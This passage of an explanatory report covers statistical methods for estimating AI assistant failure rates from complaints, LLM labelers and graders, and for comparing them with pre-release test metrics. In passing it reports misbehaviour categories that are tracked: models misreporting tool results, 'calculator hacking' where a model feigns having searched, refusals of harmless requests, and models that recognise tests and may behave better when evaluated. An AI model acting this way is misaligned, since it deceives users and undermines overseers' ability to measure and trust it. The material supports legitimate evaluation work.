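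The method assumes that people who complain about a given problem use the same words, on average, in the labeled sample and in the new texts, though the category shares can differ. If users switch from "nonexistent" to "hallucinated", so that "nonexistent" appears in only 20% of complaints about fabrications, the same calculation gives about 1%, even though the true share is still 2%.

Jerzak and colleagues note that the estimate also gets worse when complaints in different categories use similar language, or when the category shares in the labeled sample are far from those in the new texts. Their revised method uses richer measures of the text and matches new texts with similar labeled ones. It usually beat the alternatives in tests on 73 collections of text.

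A modern language model probably extracts more information from a complaint than 16 word stems contain, but the Rogan-Gladen correction still needs a similar assumption, that the labeler treats complaints within each category the same way from one week to the next.

### What a validation sample adds to the uncertainty

To estimate recall and specificity, the company needs a validation sample. Suppose reviewers carefully label 1,000 episodes drawn at random from the 8,000.

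| | Really about fabricated facts | Really about something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler marked it | 20 | 32 | 52 |
| Labeler didn't mark it | 4 | 944 | 948 |
| Total | 24 | 976 | 1,000 |

In this sample, the labeler's recall is 83.3% and its specificity is 96.7%. It marked 319 of the other 7,000 episodes, or 4.56%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula gives a corrected rate of 1.6%.

If the company treated the two error rates as exact, its 95% confidence interval would run from 1.0% to 2.2%. That is too narrow, because another 1,000 episodes would have given different rates. Lee and colleagues use a formula that includes all three sources of uncertainty:

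Variance ≈ (A + B + C) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)²

A = labeled share × (1 − labeled share) ÷ number of episodes without a human label

B = (1 − true share)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of reviewed episodes outside the category

C = (true share)² × recall × (1 − recall) ÷ number of reviewed episodes in the category

In this example, uncertainty about specificity (B) accounts for about 80% of the total. For the final interval, Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which keeps small samples from looking too certain, and cut the interval off at 0% and 100%. The resulting interval runs from just above zero to 3.2%.

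The company can also compute the interval with a bootstrap, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) does. A program resamples the validation and test sets with replacement 10,000 times and repeats the correction each time. The middle 95% of the corrected rates form the interval.

The reviewers' labels alone give 24 out of 1,000, or 2.4%, with an interval of roughly 1.5% to 3.4%. That is much narrower than the corrected interval, so for this week the company would have done better to ignore its labeler and use only the reviewers' labels. Lee and colleagues got a similar result when they compared seven language models with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two answers. None of the models was accurate enough for the correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another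 benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, makes better use of the same reviews. It takes the labeler's share and subtracts the amount by which the labeler overcounted in the validation sample:

PPI estimate = labeler's share in the other episodes − (labeler's share in the sample − reviewers' share in the sample)

Here that is 4.56% − (5.2% − 2.4%), or about 1.8%.

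A refinement called PPI++ starts from the reviewers' share instead, and uses the labeler only to adjust it:

PPI++ estimate = reviewers' share in the sample + λ × (labeler's share in the other episodes − labeler's share in the sample)

λ (lambda) controls how much weight the labeler gets. At 0 the labeler has no effect, and at 1 the formula is the same as PPI. The program picks the value that gives the smallest variance, and in this example λ is about a third. The labeler marked 5.2% of the sample but 4.56% of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more fabrications than usual. PPI++ therefore lowers the reviewers' 2.4% to 2.2%.

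*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that with large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the labeler is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be for yes-or-no labels. The margins in the table come from the paper's formulas and the example's true rates.

| Method | Estimate from this sample | Typical 95% margin (percentage points) |
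|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' labels alone | 2.4% | ±0.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.6% | ±1.5 |
| PPI | 1.8% | ±1.2 |
| PPI++ | 2.2% | ±0.7 |

The differences are larger when the labeler is poor. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predict which of two models' answers Chatbot Arena users had preferred, and used 10% of the votes for validation. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which made the Rogan-Gladen intervals nearly useless.

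### Whether one sample can serve several model versions

The proof by Chen and colleagues assumes that the validation sample is drawn at random from the same data as the other complaints. Reviews are expensive, so the company will be tempted to reuse the first week's sample after the next release, even though doing so could violate that assumption.

If the true share then doubles to 4% while the labeler's recall and specificity stay the same, the labeler will mark 6.28% of episodes. To exclude sampling error, the table assumes that the first week's sample matched the true rates exactly.

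| Method, using the first week's sample | Estimate for the new week |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0% |
| PPI | 3.6% |
| PPI++ | 2.5% |

Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer because recall and specificity don't depend on how common the category is. PPI subtracts the first week's overcount, which is now too large. PPI++, the most precise method for a single week, starts from the first week's 2% and adds only about a third of the rise in the labeled share, so it misses about three-quarters of the true increase. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, Rogan-Gladen also remained unbiased when the true share shifted, while PPI did not.

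Fiedler shows that PPI++ gives the same results as Rogan-Gladen once it is adjusted to be unbiased with an old sample. This adjustment requires setting λ to 1 ÷ (recall + specificity − 1), which is 1.22 here.

If the error rates are stable, reusing the sample also lets us estimate the change between the two weeks more precisely than either week's level. The change is (6.28% − 4.64%) ÷ 0.82, or 2 points, with a margin of about ±0.9 points, compared with about ±1.5 for either level. The margin is smaller because specificity affects only the divisor when calculating the change.

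A release can also change the labeler's error rates. If specificity drops to 96% while the true share stays at 2%, the labeler marks 5.62%, and correcting that with the old error rates gives 3.2%, a false rise of 60%.

Fiedler found a more extreme case with language models that graded other models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with validation labels from Qwen alone, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. This correction increased the error, because Gemma was only 13 points behind in the uncorrected scores. PPI++ with separate samples for the two models correctly placed Gemma ahead, but overestimated its lead at 15 points.

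Fiedler recommends calculating recall + specificity − 1 separately for each model and checking whether the values differ. A clear difference is a good reason not to share a sample between models, but finding no clear difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On math questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet using the shared sample still put Gemma 9 points behind.

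The company therefore needs at least a small new validation sample for each release it wants to compare. When it replaces the labeler, it needs fewer new reviews because it can run the new labeler on episodes that people have already reviewed.

### Choosing which episodes to review

A random sample of 1,000 episodes contains only about 20 real cases, so reviewers spend nearly all their time on complaints about something else. Pinterest has the same problem with rare violations. Its system sets each item's chance of selection from its number of views and a risk score from an existing safety model, with a small constant added so that items with very low scores can still be selected. A language model labels the selected items, and the system divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so an item that was ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much.

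The risk score determines only which items the system examines, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues report that, at the same labeling budget, the share of violations was 6 to 11 times as high in samples drawn with the score as in samples based on views alone. Relying too heavily on the score, though, makes the estimate less precise. When they raised the score to the fourth power in a simulation, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the ordinary score because a few unlikely selections had enormous weights.

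The invented company can use its labeler's marks as a simple risk score. With the same budget of 1,000 reviews, people read all 371 marked episodes and a random 629 of the 7,629 unmarked ones. They would typically confirm 136 of the marked episodes and find 2 real cases among the unmarked ones. Each unmarked episode had about an 8.2% chance of selection, so each one selected counts as 12.1 episodes. The estimate is 136 + 2 × 12.1, or about 160 real cases, which is 2.0% of the 8,000 episodes. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1.7% to 2.8%, which is narrower than the interval from any method in the earlier comparison.

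The weights are just as important when the company uses these reviews to measure the labeler. Without them, recall would appear to be 99% instead of 85%, because the sample includes every case the labeler found but only a twelfth of those it missed. Specificity would appear to be 73% instead of 97%.

The labeler's accuracy can also vary with the risk score, since complaints that look like reports of fabrication are harder to sort than complaints about billing. Suppose specificity is 90% among the 1,000 episodes with the highest scores and 98% among the other 7,000. Overall specificity is then about 97%, but an unweighted estimate from a sample with equal numbers from both groups would be about 94%. With that estimate, the Rogan-Gladen formula would correct a labeled share of 4.64% to zero. Dobi and colleagues avoid this error by using the same selection probabilities and weighting for their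 validation items as for the main sample.

All of these methods assume the reviewers' labels are correct. If reviewers wrongly confirm 1 in 200 unrelated episodes, a true share of 2.0% becomes about 2.5%, and a larger sample won't fix that. Measured against specialists' labels at Pinterest, a majority vote of three trained reviewers had an F1 score about 3 points higher than a single reviewer's. For a category this rare, a second and third person should read every episode the first reviewer confirms.

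## Comparing complaint rates with gate metrics

After these corrections, the invented company has 160 complaint episodes about fabricated facts in 10 million conversations, or 1.6 per 100,000. Its gate metric for the same failure was 3%, almost 1,900 times as high. Two things explain most of that gap. The testers picked prompts that invite factual claims, and most users who get a fabrication never complain about it. To separate the two, the company can write its complaint count as a product:

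Complaint episodes = exposure × failure rate × reporting propensity

Suppose a grader reads a random sample of the week's conversations and finds a fabrication in 80 of every 100,000. The full 10 million would then contain about 8,000 such conversations, and the 160 complaints would equal about 2% of that number.

160 = 10,000,000 × 0.0008 × 0.02

At the next release, exposure is the same but complaints rise to 640, four times as many. Suppose newspaper coverage of invented court cases has doubled the reporting propensity to 4%. Then 640 complaints correspond to 16,000 failures, or 160 per 100,000 conversations, which is twice the earlier rate. If the reporting propensity had stayed at 2%, the same count would mean that failures had quadrupled. The company needs a second measurement, such as another graded sample, to tell which happened.

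The 2% is also uncertain. If the sample had 100,000 conversations, chance alone could put the failure rate anywhere from about 63 to 100 per 100,000, and the propensity from 1.6% to 2.5%.

The number of conversations is a crude measure of exposure, because an assistant fixing a spreadsheet has little opportunity to invent a court case. Suppose all 8,000 fabrications came from 1 million conversations about law, history and books. If users start 2 million such conversations the next week and the total stays at 10 million, fabrications double even though the assistant is no worse at any task. The company should therefore count exposure separately for each kind of use if it can.

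Reporting propensity also has two parts, the share of failures users notice and the share of those they complain about. If users notice 20% of fabrications and complain about 10% of those, the propensity is 2%. A new version whose invented court cases are more plausible could halve the share users notice, and complaints would fall by half even though the model fabricates just as often.

### How much reporting varies

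No developer appears to have published a reporting propensity for an AI assistant. Drug safety researchers have measured something similar by comparing the reactions people report unprompted with those researchers find by asking patients.

*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) examines the reporting of side effects for two eye medicines made by the researchers' employer. For the glaucoma drops, staff telephoned 246 patients three times over 60 days, and the researchers compared the results with five and a half years of unprompted reports.

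| Glaucoma drops | Found by telephone | Reported unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | 94 | 75 |
| Daily doses | 14,760 | 195 million |
| Moderate or severe | None | 24% |
| Missing from the product's documentation | 3% | 25% |
| Eye irritation | 81% | 25% |

For the same number of doses, the company received about one report for every 16,600 reactions that the calls would have found. This ratio is approximate because patients may not have used every dose sold, and because the calls took place in Peru while the reports came from 13 other countries.

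The ratio also differs between reactions. Blurred vision was nearly five times as likely as eye irritation to be reported to the company, though only five patients mentioned blurred vision on the telephone. An AI company that applied one reporting propensity to every category of complaint could make an error of the same size.

Publicity can have a larger effect. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* describes a switch to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine in New Zealand. The national monitoring center received an average of 6 reports a month before any news coverage, 25.5 after newspaper stories and 79 during four months of television coverage. Some patients may also have felt worse because they expected to, which is called the nocebo effect. News stories about invented court cases can't make an assistant more prone to inventing them,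 but they may lead people to ask for court cases to test it, so coverage can raise exposure as well as reporting.

Official warnings can have a similar effect. In France, reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled after a 2001 warning. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* cautions that such increases may reflect what doctors have learned to look for.

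Severe drug reactions are more likely to be reported, but many still are not. Swedish hospital doctors said severity mattered most when they decided whether to report, yet a study of five Swedish hospitals found that staff had reported only 14% of serious reactions, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward*. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives very different reporting rates for dangerous skin reactions. Canada's monitoring program received reports of 4% of 674 cases of one life-threatening condition, while doctors at an Australian center filed reports for 72% of 81 patients.

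According to *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor*, conspicuous drug reactions may reach regulators more readily than inconspicuous ones. Visibility probably matters even more for complaints about AI assistants. Users always see a refusal, but they find out that a cited court case doesn't exist only if they check the citation. The students in the trial by Ojewale and colleagues apparently overlooked many such errors.

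### Direction, ranking and level

How much these differences matter depends on what the company wants to claim. It could say that complaints and tests moved in the same direction, that they rank the categories in the same order, or that they imply the same failure rate.

| Claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Direction agrees | Reporting propensity changed by less than the complaint rate did |
| Ranking agrees | Users report each category about equally often, and the tests are about equally hard |
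| Levels agree | The company knows the propensity and can convert the test score into a rate in ordinary use |

Each claim also requires the two categories to have matching definitions.

The easiest claim to defend is that the complaint rate and the gate metric moved in the same direction. If complaints per conversation quadruple, failures have risen unless users became at least four times as likely to report them. That would be unusual, but the New Zealand reports rose thirteenfold. A 20% rise is weak evidence because a single popular post could cause it. The company should also compare several categories or releases, since two unrelated numbers will move in the same direction about half the time.

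Ranking categories by complaint rate is riskier because users may report some failures more often than others. Suppose the assistant refuses harmless requests in 20 of every 100,000 conversations and users report 15% of those refusals, which makes 3 complaints. If it fabricates facts in 80 of every 100,000 conversations and users report 2% of those fabrications, that makes 1.6 complaints. Refusals then rank first, although fabrications are four times as common.

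Test scores can rank categories wrongly too. GPT-5.4 failed 16.9% of OpenAI's difficult test prompts about graphic violence and 6.7% of those about sexual content. But in the ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues graded, sexual content violations were eight times as common as graphic violence violations, at 110.2 and 13.7 per 100,000 replies. Ranking several releases within one category is safer, because differences between categories don't affect the ranking.

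To reconcile the two rates, the company would have to explain why 3% of test answers fail but only 0.08% of conversations do. It can calculate a conversion factor of 37.5 from this release, but that factor may not hold for the next release.

### One grader before and after release

OpenAI's deployment simulation grades ordinary traffic rather than complaints, so its results don't depend on how likely users are to report problems. That traffic includes conversations whose users noticed nothing wrong.

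As in their forecast for fabricated facts, Williams and colleagues had a new model write the next reply in past ChatGPT conversations and ran the same graders before and after the release. They chose the conversations by sampling user messages at random. They also used a separate automated audit to look for kinds of misbehavior that had no category yet.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were about disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine were mostly about deceptive behavior, such as lying about the results of a tool. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

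One of the 20 categories has the same name as the invented company's gate metric but a narrower definition. OpenAI's "fabricated facts" covers only replies that present something as true when the model's own reasoning indicates that it isn't. If the model invents a court case and nothing in its reasoning suggests a problem, the reply falls outside the category, but the user may still complain.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and OpenAI's tests with difficult prompts in 7. Three of the tests' six misses were about extremism, where every model scored zero failures and the researchers counted the tie as wrong. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was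 right 8 times and the tests 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

The forecast rates were often close as well. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so the forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be 15 or about 7.

However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had preregistered a prediction that they would be better. The simulation beat the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It beat that rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A developer can't use this difference when making a forecast, because it learns which categories changed that much only after the release.

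The largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but the real rate was 35.2.

To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because this test used the right conversations, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product, or from chance. Those differences accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

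OpenAI now reduces this problem by comparing two simulations. For GPT-5.6, it had both the new model and GPT-5.5 write replies in conversations from GPT-5.5's deployment. If the simulation distorts both rates by the same factor, the predicted direction of change is still correct, even though the rates themselves are wrong.

### When the test and real use disagree

Some of the cases with large changes show how much a test score can differ from what happens in use. OpenAI built its difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved.

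| Category and models | Failures on difficult prompts | Violations per 100,000 real replies |
|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 6.6% to 3.9% | 53.0 to 88.7 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 |
| Harassment, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 24.1% to 29.4% | 32.0 to 70.4 |

From the test result in the first row alone, a developer would have concluded that GPT-5.1 was more than twice as likely as GPT-5 to help with violent crime. In use, GPT-5.1 did so a little over half as often as GPT-5. Both results can be correct, because a model can get worse on a small set of hard requests while improving on the much more common easy ones. When failures are this rare, a few test answers can also change the score noticeably.

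Another weakness of some tests is that models can recognize them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were tests, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of those from six kinds of conventional evaluation, 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can pass the gate and still fail in use. This is a less likely explanation for the results in the table, because the difficult prompts came from real conversations.

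Williams and colleagues also tried to convert test scores into real rates. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of both numbers:

log(rate in use) = α × log(share of test answers that fail) + β

If α is 1, doubling the test failures doubles the forecast rate, but if α is 0.5, test failures have to quadruple to have the same effect. Logarithms suit this because the rates differ by large factors and the developer cares about proportional changes.

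The researchers could fit a line to only three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For violent wrongdoing, the fit gives an α of about −0.6, so doubling the test failures lowers the forecast by about a third. That relationship is not credible and probably reflects how little three points can establish. The fitted line gave a forecast of 23.7 violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, while the simulation gave 15.9, which matched the observed rate.

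The line's forecasts can also be far off for scores outside the earlier range. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the difficult prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing. Because zero has no logarithm, the researchers added half a failure. The line then forecast 0.7 violations per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

### When the grader changes

A fit like this requires scores that are comparable across models. OpenAI had changed its graders since it published GPT-5's original scores, so Williams and colleagues recomputed the scores. Otherwise, a difference between the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scores could have come from the graders instead of the models.

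OpenAI's publications show how much this can matter. Williams and colleagues took their test scores from the GPT-5.4 safety report. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published a month and a half later, gives new scores for the same older models.

| Change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | Hate | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|
| Test failures, earlier report | 2.1% to 5.7% | 0.9% to 3.4% |
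| Test failures, later report | 7.3% to 5.7% | 5.2% to 3.4% |
| Violations per 100,000 real replies | 17.8 to 39.0 | 7.2 to 12.3 |

GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 in both categories by the earlier scores, as it was in real use, but better by the later scores. Using the later scores would have made the tests wrong on two of the seven directions they got right.

GPT-5.1's failure rate for nonviolent wrongdoing fell from 16.3% in one report to 1.0% in the other. OpenAI says that scores for older models can vary slightly because it tests their latest versions and repeated runs differ, but a drop this large probably requires a larger change, such as a different grader or different prompts. In the later report, OpenAI traced a poor hate score for GPT-5.5 to requests for translations, which its policies allow. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns against comparing scores across reports, because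 policies, graders and datasets all change.

Forecasts have the same problem. OpenAI changed its simulation so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could no longer check its GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly against real traffic.

The invented company can avoid much of this trouble by saving its 2,000 test answers from every release. When it changes the grader, it can rescore the saved answers with the new grader. Without them, it would have to run the old model again, which may no longer be possible.

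### The same test on public conversations

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether the public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 could replace it. They had five OpenAI models write a new final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and graded the replies in 19 categories.

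In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the models within each category, and the WildChat ranking had an average correlation of 0.57 with the ranking from real traffic. An outsider using WildChat could therefore learn something about which models are better, but would often be wrong about a particular pair.

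WildChat's errors were largest in the six categories most relevant to AI agents, which include fabricated facts. The average error in those categories was about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few resembled the long tasks with many tools that people now give to assistants.

Complaints and a gate metric could rank releases identically without measuring the same failure. Sheahan and Carroll asked a model to look for any misbehavior in replies from 15 models by four companies. For 11 of them, they could compare the results with scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. The two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97, although their method used mostly short, ordinary chats. One explanation is that both methods mainly measure general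 quality, since a better model tends to make fewer mistakes of every kind.

### From a complaint to a comparable rate

No developer appears to have published complaint counts by category alongside the matching gate metrics. The closest published link between the two is OpenAI's factuality test, which uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor on these conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but repeated the flagged error significantly less often.

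That last result is partly to be expected from how OpenAI chose the conversations. The test uses complaints only as a source of hard questions, and each conversation is included because an older model made a particular mistake in it. A new model that makes just as many mistakes about other facts would still repeat fewer of the flagged ones.

The invented company can use complaints, like clusters of conversations, to decide which failures to look for. It can then measure how often each failure occurs by running a grader, checked against human reviewers, on random samples of traffic from each release. It compares this rate, rather than the complaint rate, with the gate metric. Before a release, it can also run the grader on simulated replies to forecast the rate.

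Suppose the two releases produce these results.

| | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints per 100,000 conversations | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| Graded failures per 100,000 conversations | 80 | 160 |
| Gate metric | 3.0% | 2.5% |

With 100,000 graded conversations from each release, the rise from 80 to 160 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gate metric moved the other way, so the test is missing something. The analysts read the 160 conversations and might find that 90 involve web search, which the test never uses. The company would then add prompts that use web search to the gate and run them on both versions.

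This works only if the grader almost never flags a good conversation. If it wrongly flagged just 3 of every 10,000 good conversations, it would add 30 false alarms per 100,000, more than a third of the first release's rate. The company should correct for these errors as it did for its labeler's. It should also check that removing users' personal details doesn't cause grading errors. OpenAI suspects that this step caused false alarms for fabricated facts in its GPT-5.5 forecasts.

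The method also can't measure rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Graders can't detect some failures because the evidence is outside the conversation. If the assistant tells a user that her meeting is at three, only she may know that it is at two. Code may run in the conversation but break on the user's computer, or a summary may misstate a report that the user has read and the grader hasn't. For these failures, a graded rate of zero is no reason to dismiss complaints.

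The company can still measure them by asking, as the eye-drop researchers did. It could pick conversations at random and ask each user a day later whether anything in the answer turned out to be wrong. Some users won't reply, and some won't have noticed an error, but the company would know how many people it asked, and someone who would never write to support might answer a single question.
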